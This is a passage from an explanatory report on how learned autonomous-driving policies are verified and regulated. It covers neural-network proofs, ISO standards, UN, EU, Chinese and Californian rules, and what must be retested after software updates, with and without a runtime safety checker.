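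The first proofs about driving networks covered networks of a similar size. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2018) studied a network that suggests motions for motorway driving. It had four layers of at most 60 units. They looked for the fastest sideways movement it could suggest towards a lane occupied by another vehicle. A limit on that speed is close to a traffic rule, but the network received a list of measurements instead of camera images.

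The rule itself is hard to write down when a policy's input is images. To prove that a camera-based policy keeps its distance, someone would have to define every possible image of a van 30 metres ahead, in any colour, weather or light. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem for an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The researchers trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, then verified the two networks together. The result covers only images that the second network can produce.

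More often, researchers prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel in one particular image changes slightly. The 2023 annual competition for verification software included traffic-sign classifiers with around a million parameters. Such a proof might establish that the network still classifies a slightly darkened picture of a stop sign as a stop sign, but not that the car will stop or that the network will recognise the next sign.

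The vision-language models in recent driving policies have around a billion parameters or more, and no one appears to have published a proof that a policy of that size obeys a traffic rule on open roads. Verification is more promising for a small learned component inside a checker, particularly if the component takes distances and speeds as input.

### What standards and laws ask for

None of the main standards and laws requires a separate runtime checker, though some make one useful.

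ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. The rating determines how rigorous development must be, from level A up to level D. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. Engineers can split a level-D requirement between two components, for example by developing one to level D and the other under ordinary quality management, or both to level B.

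Under ISO 26262, a learned policy can be paired with a checker that carries the level-D safety requirement, so the policy needs only ordinary quality management. But each component must be able to meet the original safety requirement alone, and the developer must show that the two are sufficiently independent. If both rely on the same perception network, that network must also meet level D, so the developer still has to show that a large neural network is reliable. ISO 26262 also doesn't cover cases where a camera works as designed but still misses a van. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of failure.

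ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in vehicles. Developers who follow it must argue that the AI is safe enough for its purpose and support that argument with evidence about its requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. The measures they can choose include redundant components and runtime monitors. These ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

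The UN's new rules also focus on results. In June 2026 its vehicle-regulation forum adopted two closely related texts on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template. Manufacturers must use simulation, track tests and driving on real roads to show that the system complies with traffic rules, according to UN News (2026).

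Both texts rely mainly on a safety case, a structured set of claims with arguments and evidence for each. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft template, found that the template sets no numerical performance thresholds and requires no particular technology. One clause states that the system's driving must not cause a collision, which is close to the guarantee that Mobileye's RSS formulas are meant to provide. A manufacturer could support that claim with a proof about a checker, test results for a policy, or both.

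This flexibility means that much depends on the judgment of whoever reviews the safety case. Japan's representative described the rules as relying more on management processes, safety cases and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In September 2026 Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 doesn't provide a way to assess some of its requirements. A few days later, Japan proposed considering requirements specific to end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to interpret, reproduce and trace after an accident (GlobalAutoRegs summarises both papers). The proposal sets out steps for discussion and doesn't call for a checker.

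The original text of the EU's 2022 regulation, which the Commission amended in 2026, requires a driverless system to obey the traffic rules of the country it operates in. It lists redundancy with a separate system and the use of different systems for the same function only as examples of possible safety measures. A manufacturer that chooses a backup must explain how control switches to it and where it stops being effective.

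The regulation also requires a manufacturer to show that the system doesn't increase risk compared with human driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario, so a good average doesn't make up for a policy that is dangerous around school buses. It also requires the approval authority to simulate faults in individual components to see how the system reacts, which tests whether a fallback works.

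The regulation also applies an outcome test to following distance. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. With the running example's braking rates, the car 30 metres behind the van would fail. But the regulation's formula for cut-ins assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s², and that it takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach full force. If the car in the example could brake that way and the van braked at 8 m/s², the car would need a gap of only about 13 metres and would pass. Neither result depends on whether the policy or a checker keeps the gap.

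China has gone further in breaking the general duty into tests. It presented the UN working group with a method that has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. A list that long could expose failures on rare rules if results are reported separately for each criterion.

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems as of May 2026, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides how much of the UN template to adopt. California acts after a violation. Since 1 July 2026, its police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when they observe an alleged traffic violation by a driverless car. Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting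 Requirements* (2026), the manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a potential danger to others. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the DMV then investigates and can restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's permit if the manufacturer can't fix the problem.

The notices don't distinguish a policy that learned the wrong behaviour from a checker that failed to stop it. They may reveal problems that a company's own tests missed but, like the complaints about Tesla, they don't give a violation rate. An officer also has to be there to see the violation.

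### What to test again after an update

A runtime checker's clearest advantage is that its proof still holds after developers retrain the policy. Without a checker, any change to the weights could affect compliance with any rule, so developers have to test every rule again. The table shows what a careful developer would repeat after four kinds of change.

| What changed | Policy alone | Policy with a checker |
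|---|---|---|
| The policy's weights | Every rule, in closed loop | Rules the checker doesn't cover, how often it intervenes, and how the car drives afterwards |
| A perception network that both use | Every rule, in closed loop | The same, plus the sensing errors assumed in the proof |
| A traffic rule | Retraining, then every rule | The rewritten rule, its conflicts with other rules, and how often the checker intervenes |
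| The brakes or the vehicle's load | Every rule that depends on stopping or control | The braking rate in the proof, the fallback, and how often the checker intervenes |

The second row matters most for end-to-end systems, where retraining usually changes perception and planning together. After retraining, a developer can keep the old evidence about the checker's sensing only if the checker has its own perception. Even then, the whole system needs testing, since Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after an update to its predictions of other road users.

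Developers can save some work by running a new version on old recordings. If engineers have already confirmed that the previous version chose correctly at three million recorded red lights, and the new version chooses differently at only 2,000 of them, they need to review only those 2,000. This works less well for following distance, because the recordings show gaps that the previous version created. A new version that drives closer to the vehicle ahead will end up in positions the recordings don't cover, so it needs closed-loop tests as well.

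The law doesn't always treat an update as a new system. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software version and to change the identifier when an update alters a function the regulation covers. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers may apply for a new approval under the UN rules to distinguish software for cars already on the road from software for new cars, and authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

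In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that regulators audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, testing and control of changes, which would avoid a new approval for every model update (GlobalAutoRegs). But an audit is weaker evidence about a particular version than a test of that version, because a company with good procedures can still release a model that has stopped obeying a rule that rarely applies.
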